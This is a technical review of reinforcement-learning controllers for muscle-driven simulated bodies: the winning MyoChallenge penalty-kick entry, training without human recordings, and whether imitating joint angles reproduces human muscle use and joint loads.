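Completing a clip is a lenient standard, since the body only has to stay within half a metre of the recording on average. The position error of about 4 centimetres is better evidence of close tracking. The model with 290 muscles did no worse than the one with 80.

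The largest body failed about three of the 108 clips in each test run. Its failure rate on the 946 training clips was almost the same, so the policy had evidently learned more than the clips it practised on. But the test clips show the same five kinds of movement as the training clips, so the results are little evidence of how the policy would cope with another kind, such as a kick.

### The penalty kick

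The simulated player stood behind a ball, facing a goal 7.32 metres wide with a keeper on the line. In the first phase, the player always started from the same place and the keeper stood still. In the second phase, the starting position varied by up to a metre, small random errors disturbed the joint angles, and the keeper moved in 40% of attempts. The player had ten seconds instead of twenty.

Wang and colleagues also list an evaluation setting in which the starting position varied by up to 2.5 metres and the keeper moved in 90% of attempts, at 3.5 to 5.5 metres per second.

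The speed of the kick matters when the keeper can move. If the ball starts at the usual penalty distance of 11 metres and travels at 10 metres per second, it takes 1.1 seconds to arrive, long enough for a keeper moving at 4.5 metres per second to cover about 5 metres. At half that ball speed, the keeper could cross the whole goal. A gentle kick that works well in the first phase may therefore do poorly in the second.

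### Where the imitation reward stops

Of the three experts, the team used only the one that specialised in walking forwards. Wang and colleagues call it Expert 1 and Simos and colleagues call it the second expert, perhaps because the first numbering starts at zero. It had trained for 10,000 rounds. If each round used the 51,200 simulation steps that Simos and colleagues describe, the expert had trained for nearly 200 days of simulated time on less than two hours of human movement.

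The next task was to walk to a destination, with no recording to follow. The policy still needed a target pose as input, so the team gave it an artificial one. They set the target for each body part to that part's current position, except for the pelvis, whose target was the destination.

At this stage the team removed the position and velocity terms that compared the body with a recording. It replaced them with

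$$r^{track} = \delta_{t-1} - \delta_t, \qquad r^{success} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_t < 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the distance in metres from the pelvis to the target at step $t$. Simos and colleagues list a weight of 0.8 for the first term and 20 for the second. Walking a whole metre towards the target therefore earns 0.8 in total, while each step spent within 10 centimetres of it earns 20.

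The first term is close to the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues analysed, with $-\delta$ as the potential, so walking in circles earns nothing overall. With the discount factor of 0.99, the exact form would be $\delta_{t-1} - 0.99\,\delta_t$. The team's version subtracts an extra hundredth of the remaining distance at each step, which encourages the same movement as the task does.

According to Wang and colleagues, this reward makes the policy approach the target "while maintaining a natural gait", but neither new term measures gait. A body that hopped to the target would earn as much as one that walked there at the same pace. The effort penalty and any upright bonus seem to have stayed in place, but neither compares the body's movement with a person's. The natural gait must have come mostly from what the expert had already learned, perhaps with some help from the artificial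 input.

Targets could be anywhere in a 2-by-2-metre square around the body, including behind it. Simos and colleagues trained the policies for another 5,000 to 10,000 rounds, depending on the body. They report that the policies learned side steps and diagonal backward steps absent from the recordings, and they judged the gait still realistic.

For the kick, the team put the target at the ball and changed the reward again:

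$$r^{kick} = \begin{cases} v_x & \text{if } v_x \ge 0.01 \text{ and } v_x \ge |v_y| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$v_x$ is the ball's speed towards the goal and $v_y$ is its sideways speed, both in metres per second. (The original formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) A ball moving forwards at 5 metres per second earns 5 if its sideways speed is 2, but nothing if its sideways speed is 6.

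This term is a rather loose proxy for scoring. It gives full reward to any shot within 45 degrees of straight ahead, but from 11 metres each post is only about 18 degrees from the centre line, so a shot at 45 degrees would miss by more than 7 metres. Wang and colleagues also refer to a goal-scoring reward when they explain why the policy learned to shoot towards the corners, but their formula doesn't include one.

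The resulting policy scored in about 25% of attempts in the contest's evaluation setting. It had trained in easier conditions, without joint errors and with only small changes to the starting position.

### A student for the contest's inputs

The team could not enter this policy in the contest directly, because it took the 453 numbers of the KINESIS format as input. The contest environment supplied other information, such as muscle lengths, muscle forces and the position of the ball. The team therefore used the kicking policy as a teacher to train a student policy that took the contest's inputs.

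First, the teacher took many penalties in the contest environment, with random joint errors and starting positions. The team kept only the successful attempts and recorded the inputs in both formats, along with the teacher's muscle commands. It then used behaviour cloning to train the student to produce the same commands from the contest's inputs.

The student then learned through on-policy behaviour cloning, a version of DAgger with the teacher as the expert. While the student controlled the body, the simulator produced inputs for both student and teacher, so the teacher could supply its own commands for every state the student reached.

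In 2018, Rane tried cloning and DAgger on commands from computed muscle control, without success. Servette MyoClub's teacher was a better source of commands because it already controlled a body using only its muscles.

The student scored in 34% of attempts, compared with the teacher's 25%, even though its muscle activations did not seem especially close to the teacher's. The average squared difference between them ended at about 0.019, which is a typical difference of 0.14 per muscle on a scale from 0 to 1.

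Wang and colleagues suggest that the student benefited from the contest's inputs and from practising with random errors. Keeping only the successful attempts may also have helped. They don't report how many kicks each percentage is based on. A nine-point gap could easily be chance with 100 kicks each, but almost certainly not with 1,000 each.

A separate analysis of the entry suggests that closely matching a controller's commands does not ensure matching its performance. The team looked for patterns in which the commands to many muscles rise and fall together. Fifty patterns accounted for 95% of the variation in the commands, but when the team limited the policy to a set number of patterns, it needed at least 120 to keep 95% of its performance. Evidently, some small corrections that account for little of the variation were important to performance.

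In the last stage, the team trained the student for 100,000 steps with PPO, the algorithm Rane had used. To protect the walking it had learned, the team considered smaller updates, a lower learning rate and an added penalty for departing from the cloned behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{PPO} + \lambda_{BC}\,\mathcal{L}_{BC}$$

The first part is the standard PPO loss, the second measures the difference from the behaviour to be copied, and $\lambda_{BC}$ sets the balance between them. This is imitation again, but the formula uses another policy as the model to copy instead of recordings of a person.

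| Stage | What training encouraged | Comparison with recordings | Goals scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion imitation | Matching recorded positions and velocities | Yes | |
| Reaching a target | Moving the pelvis to the target | No | |
| Kicking (teacher) | Forward speed of the ball | No | 25% |
| Cloning (student) | Matching the teacher's muscle commands | No | 34% |
| Final reinforcement learning | Task reward, with limits on change | No | About 34% |

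The last stage left the scoring rate where it was but used much less energy.

### The result of the contest

Servette MyoClub scored in 100% of attempts in the first phase and 32% in the second, with an effort of 1.3174. No other team had a ranked result in the second phase. Wang and colleagues also report 0% for two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, trained from scratch.

Because only one entry was ranked, its effort figure cannot be compared with another ranked team's. The rule that uses effort to separate teams within 10% of each other never applied, so the energy the team saved in the last stage could not have changed its place.

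The papers describe the results more favorably than these numbers justify. Wang and colleagues write that the finished policy "consistently converted" penalties against static, random and adversarial keepers, and Simos and colleagues claim that their version consistently beat all three. They describe a test of 1,000 simulated kicks in their own adaptation of the contest environment. In the contest's second phase, the policy failed to score on about two out of three kicks.

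The team thought the student policy might have stopped improving because its inputs lacked the goalkeeper's state, although the same paper lists the keeper's position among the inputs. Without the keeper's position, a policy can shoot hard or vary its shots, but it can't aim for the open side.

### What the walking prior contributed

Wang and colleagues illustrate the policy at three stages. Starting from an untrained network, the body had no useful way to reach the ball. With the original KINESIS policy, which had not been trained on the penalty kick, the body moved towards the ball and touched it. After the full procedure, it walked up to the ball and kicked it.

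KINESIS could reach a target even though it had only trained to track the next pose of a recording. A pose with the pelvis in a new place was similar enough to the recorded poses for KINESIS to follow it there. Any later training could therefore start from a body that already touched the ball occasionally and moved it.

The kicking reward gives almost no guidance to a policy that can't already walk. The reward stays at zero until the ball moves, so a body that falls after one step scores the same as one that walks most of the way to the ball and then falls. Wang and colleagues report that training from scratch with this reward failed entirely.

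That comparison doesn't show that recordings were necessary. The team trained its own policy to walk to targets before training it to kick, and the attempt from scratch apparently had no such stage. A policy trained without recordings might also have reached the ball if it had learned in steps.

Simos and colleagues ran a more careful test on the 80-muscle body. They took an untrained network with the same architecture as a KINESIS expert and trained it for 5,000 rounds to reach targets, leaving out only the imitation. It learned to stand and move towards the target, but it kept one leg stiff on the ground and pushed itself along with the other. The pretrained policy, trained on the same task, moved both hips in a regular and roughly symmetrical cycle.

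This comparison is good evidence for the value of the recordings, and it isolates their effect better than anything from the 2024 contest. Both policies were trained to reach the target, but they moved very differently because they had started differently. The reward evidently did not prevent the dragging gait, and the walking prior made training much less likely to produce it. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained policy also had the simulated practice from its imitation stage, and more training might eventually have improved the other policy.

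Training from imitation through to the kicking teacher took about 14 days on one graphics processor and 128 processor threads, not counting the student's training. Li and colleagues report that KINESIS took about 10 days to train on similar hardware. If both figures describe the same procedure, learning to reach and kick added roughly four days. Fourteen days on 128 threads is about 43,000 thread-hours, hundreds of times the 100 CPU-hours of Rane's entry, although the body had 15 times as many muscles.

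### A human walk and an unpractised kick

Wang and colleagues announced the contest as a step towards the full agility of human athletes. In assessing the winning kick, they later wrote that the reward maximises the ball's forward speed but does not explicitly capture the sequencing of a human kick, and that the simulated kicks lacked the top speed and precise aim of elite players.

In a practised kick, the hip and thigh swing forward first and then the shin whips through, passing speed down the leg. Players also stretch muscles just before shortening them, which makes the contraction more powerful. A reward for ball speed could in principle lead a policy to both techniques, since both make the ball go faster. But it also rewards simply swinging a foot into the ball, and a policy that starts from walking will learn that first.

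The recordings showed people walking and running, so they couldn't help with this part. Teams could have obtained kicking data, though, because the organisers provided a tool that turned any uploaded video into joint movements for a simulated skeleton, and demonstrated it with a penalty kick. The published account of the winning entry doesn't mention using the tool. A team could test how much of the missing technique is due to the data by adding kicking clips to the imitation stage and keeping the other stages the same.

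Li and colleagues list tendons that don't stretch among the known simplifications of muscle models like the simulator's. Real tendons store energy, so a simulated kick that perfectly copies a player's movement might still send the ball away more slowly than the real one.

### Shared starting policies

Fourteen days of training is too much to expect of most competitors. Wang and colleagues plan to move future contests to simulation on graphics processors and to use pretrained checkpoints (saved copies of a trained policy) from MuscleMimic, the 416-muscle system of Li and colleagues. MyoSuite already uses MuscleMimic in its full-body tutorials.

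MuscleMimic's checkpoints completed about 93% of unseen clips, and Li and colleagues say that adapting one to new movements takes hours instead of days. If every team started from the same checkpoint, the ranking would depend less on who could afford the pretraining. All the bodies would also start with a human gait, but whether they kept it would depend on each team's reward and how long the team trained with it.

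A shared checkpoint can also fail after small changes to the body model or test settings. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) reports that MuscleMimic's released policy works only with the version of the body model it was trained on. A later version reversed a sign in the formulas that link the movements of the left knee, and the policy then failed every clip. Even on the right version, failures on unseen clips rose from an average of 3.7 to 19 without the small random variations that the default test adds to the policy's commands. Organisers who hand out a checkpoint would also have to specify the exact body model and test settings.

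MyoChallenge had run at NeurIPS every year since 2022, but it is not among the 16 competitions accepted for the 2026 conference (NeurIPS, 2026), so the plan could not be tried in a contest there that year.

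## How far did teams get towards natural gait without recordings?

Servette MyoClub's simulated soccer player learned to walk from recordings of people. Firework won the 2018 contest with a simulated body that learned without recordings, and the team judged its walk natural. The contest allowed human data, but most teams relied on their own idea of how people walk to choose the order of the training tasks or to write extra penalties. Later researchers tried to rely less on this judgement by training simulated bodies to avoid effort and pain.

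### From a sprint to a walk

Firework found that training from scratch at a low speed led to odd gaits, so it first rewarded the body for running as fast as possible. According to the team's chapter in the volume by Kidziński and colleagues, the body reached more than 4 metres per second with a natural running gait. The team then changed the target speed directly to 1.25 metres per second. The body fell much less often, but it still fell too often and its movements didn't look natural enough.

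Lowering the target speed gradually worked better. Firework did this in five equal steps, starting each one with the policy from the previous step. If the target went from 4 to 1.25 metres per second, each step lowered it by 0.55. By the end, the body walked at 1.25 metres per second with a gait the team thought resembled a person's.

This policy walked at only one speed, but the contest kept changing the requested velocity. Firework collected examples of the policy walking, replaced the requested velocity in the data with random values, and retrained the policy on this data by supervised learning. This trained the policy to walk at 1.25 metres per second whatever velocity was requested, which gave it a stable gait to start from. Firework then used reinforcement learning with random requested velocities to train it to follow them.

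To test the curriculum, Firework ran this last stage three times from the curriculum's policy and three times from scratch, with the same network design. The curriculum runs had better scores, stability and gaits, while the runs from scratch ended in the familiar crab-like walk. But the curriculum runs had more training in total, so the comparison doesn't show how well the runs from scratch would have done with the same amount of training. The team judged the gaits by eye.

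Firework wrote that the question of why fast running leads to a better gait "is not yet fully answered". Song and colleagues suggest that a body can move slowly in many odd ways, but that there are few ways to move very fast and most of them are close to a human sprint. Simple mechanics supports part of this. A walking body swings over its planted foot like an upside-down pendulum, and gravity can hold it on that path only up to a speed of $\sqrt{gL}$, which is about 3 metres per second for a leg length $L$ of 0.9 metres. At 4 metres per second, a body therefore has to run or hop.

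But speed doesn't rule out hopping, and other results suggest that learning to move fast first isn't enough to produce a natural gait. Every team in 2017 trained for speed, yet the joint angles of high-scoring entries still differed from those of human runners. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (Akimov, 2019) describes a 2019 entry that also learned to move fast before it learned to follow commands. It came third, but it often side-stepped towards its targets, perhaps because its first training stage rewarded speed in any direction. Firework probably benefited from the combination of running forwards and slowing down gradually.

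### Penalties for gaits that looked wrong

Other teams watched their simulated bodies and wrote a penalty for each fault they saw. The fifth-placed team of 2018 noticed that its body walked sideways early in training. Written with vectors, its penalty for this was

$$p^{sideways} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the requested velocity and $\mathbf{f}$ is a horizontal arrow of length 1 that points the way the pelvis faces. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between where the body faces and where it should be going. The penalty is 0 for a body that faces its direction of travel, 0.29 at 45 degrees and 1 for a body that walks exactly sideways. For a body walking backwards, like NNAISENSE's Dancer, it is 2, the maximum.

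The team used this penalty partly because it wanted a natural gait, but also for a practical reason. The largest change in direction was 22.5 degrees, so a body that side-steps instead of turning can be 67.5 degrees off after three such changes the same way. The team considered errors above 22.5 degrees unmanageable. In its hardest episode of the final round, the entry scored 9,829, which was 72 points below its average. The team believed that many competitors had a larger gap.

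The same team wrote a second penalty, for "scissor legs", which measures how far each foot crosses to the opposite side of the pelvis. A left foot that lands 5 centimetres to the right of the pelvis adds 0.05, and a foot on its own side adds nothing.

Jolly Roger's penalty for crossed legs used a less direct measurement. It multiplied the scalar triple product of three vectors by 10 and applied the result only when it was negative:

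$$p^{crossing} = 10 \cdot \min\{(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{l}, \mathbf{r}),\, 0\}$$

The vectors run from the pelvis to the head, the left toe and the right foot. If the trunk is upright, the sign of their triple product depends on whether the path from pelvis to left foot to right foot runs clockwise or anticlockwise seen from above. Crossing the legs reverses that direction, but so does moving both uncrossed feet from in front of the pelvis to behind it. The formula was therefore only a rough proxy for crossed legs. Akimov used the same triple product a year later.

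Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth in 2018, had the longest list of penalties. It covered straight knees, legs that pointed sideways, crossed legs, a pelvis that faced the wrong way and feet that pointed away from the requested direction. He found that the knee penalty helped the body walk more naturally.

Ljungström used only penalties because, in his trials with positive bonuses, the agent "would optimize towards fake rewards". For example, with a bonus of one point per simulation step for bent knees, the agent could get 1,000 points an episode by crouching on the spot. With a penalty for straight knees, crouching only avoids the penalty, and the agent still has to walk to gain points.

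The bonus and penalty versions differ by exactly one point at every step, so they give the same difference in score between two bodies that both stay up for the full ten seconds. The choice matters when bodies fall, which untrained ones do constantly. With a bonus, every extra second of crouching earns more points, so the policy can learn to crouch long before it learns to walk.

Akimov's experience in 2019 fits this explanation. He tried a bonus for bending the knees but removed it. A large weight left the body stuck in a crouch, and a small one had no effect. He didn't report trying a penalty instead, so the problem may have been the knee measure itself.

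Ljungström thought that his penalties had sped up learning by excluding known bad postures, but had probably also kept the agent from exploring gaits that would have scored better. Designers can penalize only the faults they have seen or predicted, so a body can avoid all five of Ljungström's faults and still walk in a way that no person does.

The jbr team changed its reward in two stages to make learning easier, without mentioning gait at all. For the first seven hours it used

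$$r = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{target} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{target} \rVert^2}$$

which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for standing still at any requested speed. After that, a step earned a positive reward only if its official reward was above 9.5, and otherwise it cost one point. In the team's tests, this raised the average score from 8,355 to 9,098 and cut the share of episodes with a fall from 36% to 21%.

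### The leading entries of 2019

The top three teams of 2019 again used no human recordings, although the organisers had supplied some. The winning team, which included most of Firework's members, reused the speed curriculum. The second-placed team's paper, *Sample Efficient Ensemble Learning with Catalyst.RL* (2020), describes running several algorithms and settings in parallel and picking the best. Akimov combined his two training stages with penalties for crossed legs, effort and straying from the requested velocity.

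The winning entry produced varied movements without recordings. According to Song and colleagues, the body could start from standing, turn 180 degrees in a single step, walk to a target and stop there. It fell in 1.3% of the 5,000 episodes in the winning team's own test.

The winning team's paper, *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*, reports that a large penalty on muscle use made the body less flexible and less robust, possibly because it kept the agent from exploring efficient gaits. The team therefore trained without the penalty and added it once the body could walk.

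### Walking learned from effort and pain

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) made the strongest later case for doing without demonstrations. In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, they turned this two-stage treatment of effort into an automatic rule and trained four simulated bodies with the same reward and no recordings to imitate. Their journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), gives the full formulas.

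Their method builds on DEP-RL. Random commands to many muscles tend to cancel out, so DEP-RL replaces some of them with a simple feedback rule called differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP). The rule strengthens the links between muscles and sensors whose signals have recently changed together, so a small chance movement can grow into a coordinated swing of the whole leg. During training, the rule occasionally takes over from the policy for a few steps, and the policy learns from what happens.

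DEP-RL had already produced robust movement, including a running ostrich with 120 muscles, but the bodies tensed opposing muscles and bent their joints too far. Better exploration had helped the bodies move without making the movement natural. Schumacher and colleagues therefore added costs to the reward:

$$r = r_{vel} - c_{effort} - c_{pain}$$

The first term rewards speed. It equals $\exp[-(v - 1.2)^2]$ below 1.2 metres per second and 1 at any higher speed. A body that stands still gets 0.24, a far smaller share of the maximum than in 2018.

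The effort cost has three parts:

$$c_{effort} = \alpha(t)\sum_m a_m^3 + \frac{w_1}{M}\sum_m \big(u_m - u_m^{prev}\big)^2 + w_2\, n_{active}$$

where $a_m$ is the activation of muscle $m$, $u_m$ is its excitation, $M$ is the number of muscles and $n_{active}$ is the number with an activation above 0.15. The cube makes strong contractions expensive, since doubling an activation multiplies its cost by eight. The second part encourages smooth commands by charging for sudden changes. The third encourages the body to leave most muscles nearly idle, as people do with many leg muscles while a leg swings forward.

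The pain cost is

$$c_{pain} = w_3 \sum_i \tau_i^{lim} + w_4 \max\Big(0,\; \frac{F}{W} - 1.2\Big)$$

where $\tau_i^{lim}$ is the torque that pushes joint $i$ back when it bends past its limit, $F$ is the total force of the ground on the feet and $W$ is the body's weight. A landing at 1.5 times body weight adds $0.3\,w_4$, and an ordinary step adds little or nothing.

The pain penalty was necessary because a simulated body can reduce its effort penalty by pushing its knee backwards against the joint limit and standing on the locked leg. In experiments that removed one part of the reward at a time, removing the pain penalty produced the least human-like gaits.

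Schumacher and colleagues ran into the same problem with effort as the 2019 winners. If they used a strong effort cost from the start, learning collapsed, probably because the policy discovered that it could avoid the cost by barely using its muscles. They therefore let the weight $\alpha$ start at zero and adjusted it after every episode:

1. If the average speed reward has been above a threshold for several episodes, the weight goes up by a small amount.
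2. If the average has only just risen above the threshold, the weight stays the same and future increases become 10% smaller.
3. If the average is below the threshold, the weight goes down.

With the preprint's settings, "several" means about four episodes after a long failure, so each such recovery makes later increases about a third smaller ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Simple bodies reached a high effort weight quickly, but complex ones collapsed many times before the increases became small enough for them to keep up.

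### How human was the result?

Schumacher and colleagues averaged the simulated hip, knee and ankle angles over many strides. They then calculated the share of the stride in which these averages fell within one standard deviation of human data.

| Controller and body | Muscles | Simulator | Match to human gait | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex-based, 2D | 18 | Hyfydy | 68% | 2.5 m |
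| Learned, 2D | 18 | Hyfydy | 67% | 10.4 m |
| Learned, 3D | 22 | Hyfydy | 73% | 5.6 m |
| Learned, 3D with jointed trunk | 90 | Hyfydy | 50% | 10.6 m |
| Learned, 3D MyoSuite legs | 80 | MuJoCo | 43% | Not tested |

If human joint angles follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person is within one standard deviation of the average about 68% of the time, so a 100% match is not the right target. The two simpler bodies did about as well as a person would. A fairly natural gait can also score poorly if its joint angles are slightly mistimed or offset.

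The results for the complex bodies were clearly worse. The 90-muscle body bent its knees too little. The 80-muscle body, a version of the legs used in MyoChallenge, swayed from side to side, and the force under its feet lacked the two peaks of a human step. The researchers suggest that the simulator may be partly responsible, because Hyfydy models stretchy tendons and MuJoCo doesn't. (Geijtenbeek, one of the authors, owns the Hyfydy software.) The two bodies also differ in their muscle geometry and feet, so comparing them can't isolate the simulator's effect.

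The percentages describe only the best gaits the method found. Schumacher and colleagues trained each body ten times and chose the most human-like policy from any point in any run. They had also tuned the cost weights to improve the match with human data. Human data therefore influenced both the tuning and the selection, although no policy was trained to follow a recording. The same weights worked for all four bodies, which makes it less likely that the tuning fitted the quirks of one model.

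The researchers also tried calculated metabolic energy, energy per distance travelled and a fixed effort weight, but all three led to gaits further from human data, even when muscle activity was low. They conjecture that saving energy "is not enough of an incentive" when a learning algorithm is this flexible. These results count against the early contest organisers' hope that realistic muscles and a penalty for effort would be enough to produce natural gait.

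### Recordings or costs?

Both routes depend on knowledge of human movement, but in different forms. An imitation reward needs recordings of each kind of movement, fitted to the simulated body. Schumacher and colleagues needed only average gait curves as data, but they had to decide which costs matter and where to set limits, such as 1.2 times body weight. The 2018 penalties needed no data, but a designer had to keep watching for new faults.

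Computing time is harder to compare. Schumacher and colleagues could train even their largest bodies in under a day, while KINESIS took about ten days. But KINESIS also learned to turn, run and walk backwards, whereas their policies only walked straight ahead at one speed. The one-day figure also excludes the training runs needed to tune the weights. In 2018, Rane's entry, which used recordings, had the lowest reported computing time in the top ten.

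In principle, penalties for effort and pain can apply to any movement, including ones nobody has recorded. They also still apply after a stumble, when a recording may contain no matching pose. The learned 2D walker walked four times as far as the reflex-based one on uneven ground, although it had trained only on flat ground. To switch from walking to running, the researchers had to change more than the target speed. They removed the effort penalty and the cap on muscle excitation. They also added a penalty for limbs hitting each other, because the bodies often crossed their legs and hopped. They tested only walking and running, and say it is unclear whether the reward would work for other tasks.

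Evidence of naturalness also varies in quality. Most competition teams judged their gaits by eye. The 43% match for the 80-muscle legs and the 4-centimetre tracking error of KINESIS are measurements, but they measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

In 2025, Simos and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing KINESIS against DEP-RL and DynSyn, two methods that learn without demonstrations, on the same 80-muscle legs. In forward walking, the muscle activity of KINESIS correlated significantly better with recordings of human muscles. This favours imitation over those two methods, but perhaps not over learning without demonstrations in general. DEP-RL on its own was known for tensing opposing muscles, which the effort and pain penalties were meant to correct, so a baseline without those penalties would be fairly easy to beat.

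A designer can also build human coordination into the controller rather than into the reward or the starting poses. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) compares a controller that commands every muscle separately with one that commands muscles in coordinated groups. Over five training runs each, the controller with separate commands earned more reward, but the grouped one matched human muscle activity better in level walking.

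Some newer work treats the two routes as compatible. *MSK-Bench* (2026) sets common tests for several kinds of controller and compares their muscle activity with human recordings from walking, running and climbing stairs. In *Beyond Kinematics* (2026), the policy's reward adds points for matching recorded joint angles and subtracts them for high muscle activation and for sudden changes in it. These penalties are much like two of the three effort terms that Schumacher and colleagues used without recordings.

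## Does copying human joint angles also give human muscle use and joint loads?

KINESIS's muscle use was closer to a person's than that of two controllers trained without demonstrations, but this comparison doesn't show that it was close to human. A reward for copying joint angles doesn't depend on which muscles produce them, and a body has many more muscles than joints. The 80-muscle legs used in MyoChallenge have 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, according to Wang and colleagues.

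The difference matters for the contests' purpose because a surgeon planning an operation needs to know how hard the muscles pull and how much load a joint carries, as well as how the leg swings.

### Two muscles at one joint

Take a knee with one muscle that straightens it and one that bends it. Each pulls along a line 5 centimetres from the centre of the joint, a distance known as the moment arm. The net torque is

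$$\tau = 0.05\,(F_{straighten} - F_{bend})$$

Suppose the movement needs 20 newton-metres, and each muscle can pull with at most 2,000 newtons. A relaxed leg and a tense leg can both supply that torque:

| | Relaxed leg | Tense leg |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the straightening muscle | 400 N | 900 N |
| Force of the bending muscle | 0 N | 500 N |
| Net torque | 20 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Compression of the joint by the muscles | 400 N | 1,400 N |
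| Activations | 0.20 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.25 |
| Sum of squared activations | 0.04 | 0.265 |

The knee moves the same way in both cases, so an imitation reward based on its angle would also be the same. But both muscles run roughly along the bone, so their forces add up and compress the joint. The tense leg compresses the knee 3.5 times as hard and uses more than six times the effort, measured by squared activation.

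Adding equal force to two opposing muscles with equal moment arms doesn't change the joint torque, so infinitely many force patterns produce the same torque. A model with 80 muscles and 28 degrees of freedom has at most 28 torque equations for 80 unknown muscle forces at any moment. Limits on each muscle's strength narrow the range of solutions but don't reduce it to one.

People don't always choose the relaxed pattern, because tensing opposing muscles steadies a joint.

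Movement constrains ground forces and joint torques more than it constrains muscle forces. When only one foot is on the ground, the ground force and joint torques follow from the body's mass and acceleration, but when both feet are down, the legs can share the load in different ways. Imitation should therefore get the ground forces and joint torques roughly right while leaving muscle use much less constrained.

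### Ground forces and joint torques

Li and colleagues had a policy controlling their 416-muscle model, MuscleMimic, reproduce five recorded walks three times each. They then compared the average stride on several measures with human averages from treadmill and level-ground walking at about 1.2 metres per second.

Correlation is 1 if two curves rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The joint angles had an average correlation of 0.90 with the human data, and the joint torques had a correlation of 0.79 with the treadmill data, the only set that included torques. In running at 1.8 metres per second, the joint angles had a correlation of 0.81. The ground force had two peaks per step in walking and one in running, as it does in people.

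The human data came from different people than those whose movements the policy had copied, so some of the mismatch must come from ordinary differences between people.

*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using movement, ground forces and muscle activity recorded simultaneously from one man, chosen because his height and weight were close to those of the 700-muscle model. The simulated ground forces correlated with his at about 0.85 overall. The correlation was above 0.93 for the vertical force, so the match was weaker for the forces along the ground, which brake the body and push it forwards.

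Timing can be worse than these correlations imply. The muscle-driven version of *KinTwin* reproduced joint angles with an average error of only 1.7 degrees, but its footstep timing differed from that measured by a sensor walkway by 120 milliseconds at landing and 135 milliseconds at lift-off. Each error is more than a tenth of a 1.1-second stride, about as long as both feet stay on the ground together in ordinary walking.

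A small error in position can cause a large error in timing. A foot that comes down at 0.2 metres per second lands a tenth of a second early if it is 2 centimetres too low. The *KinTwin* reward left out the absolute height of the pelvis to allow for small differences between the simulated and real floors.

A version with motors at the joints instead of muscles did better, with timing errors of 80 milliseconds for landing and 71 for lifting off. Both versions could use residual forces on the pelvis, but these don't clearly explain the errors. Without them, the motor-driven version's error rose to 185 milliseconds for landing and fell to 41 for lifting off.

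The reward can also include force measurements. *ImpedanceMimic* (2026) rewards a policy for matching force-plate readings as well as recorded movement. The weight on vertical forces rises from 0.25 to 0.5 during training, so the policy learns to copy the movement before it has to get the forces right. The finished policy doesn't need a force plate. It sets each joint's stiffness and damping directly and has no muscles, so the method doesn't address the choice between the relaxed and the tense leg.

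### Muscle activity

Simos and colleagues tested KINESIS against electromyography (EMG) from nine people. They averaged each muscle's activity over many strides and calculated the correlation between the simulated and human curves. They also compared the people's curves with each other, in 36 pairs, which gives a realistic upper limit. A policy that reached this limit would predict a person's muscle activity as well as another person's recordings do.

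In forward walking, KINESIS did better than DynSyn and DEP-RL but remained below that limit. Li and colleagues put its correlations at roughly 0 to 0.45. The 290-muscle body had the closest match of the three. For running and backward walking, Simos and colleagues showed that the activity of several muscles followed the human pattern.

KINESIS's joint angles were only slightly closer to human ones than those of the two other methods, and its errors were significantly larger than the differences between one person and another. So better joint angles can't be the whole reason for its advantage in muscle activity. Simos and colleagues think imitation is responsible, but the three methods also differ in how they explore and what they reward, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

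The test helped find a fault in a body model. The 86-muscle version tracked recordings about as well as the others, but its muscle activity was less humanlike than the simpler 80-muscle version's. Collaborators later found that the 86-muscle version's upper body was unrealistically heavy, which may explain the difference. Tracking error alone did not reveal the problem, presumably because the policy could move the extra weight along the same path by using the muscles differently.

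Li and colleagues compared MuscleMimic's muscle activity with that of people for eight muscles of the right leg in walking. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the muscle, the training run and the balance between tracking and effort. The best were about as high as the correlations between two people. Overall, the policy did about as well as static optimisation, a standard method that calculates muscle activity separately for each moment of a recorded movement.

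The tested walks came from the training set, so unfamiliar movements can't explain the mismatch. Li and colleagues attribute it to redundancy, since different muscle patterns can produce the same movement and training for accurate movement doesn't reward the controller for matching the pattern people use.

For scale, if a muscle's activity rises and falls smoothly once per stride, a simulated muscle with the right pattern but a delay of 15% of a stride would have a correlation of about 0.6. A 22% delay would lower it to about 0.2. Real muscles often work in shorter bursts, so smaller delays can lower the correlation just as much.

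### One walk, three ways to use the muscles

Wei and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of redundancy. They trained some policies to copy a man's walk with only an imitation reward, others to copy the same walk with an added penalty on muscle power, and others with an added reward for matching his EMG in ten muscles.

| Policy | Muscles in the model | Human EMG | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
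| KINESIS (Simos and colleagues) | 80, 86 or 290 | Nine people | About 0 to 0.45 |
| MuscleMimic (Li and colleagues) | 416 | Eight muscles, two data sets | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Imitation only (Wei and colleagues) | 700 | Ten muscles, one man | 0.48 on average (0.01 to 0.90) |
| Imitation and power penalty (Wei and colleagues) | 700 | Same | 0.57 on average (0.23 to 0.88) |
| Imitation and EMG reward (Wei and colleagues) | 700 | Same | 0.97 on average (0.91 to 0.995) |

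All three kinds of policy walked with nearly identical joint angles, and their ground forces were almost equally close to the man's, with correlations of 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83 in the order of the table. It would therefore have been hard to tell from the movement and ground forces alone which policy used its muscles as he did.

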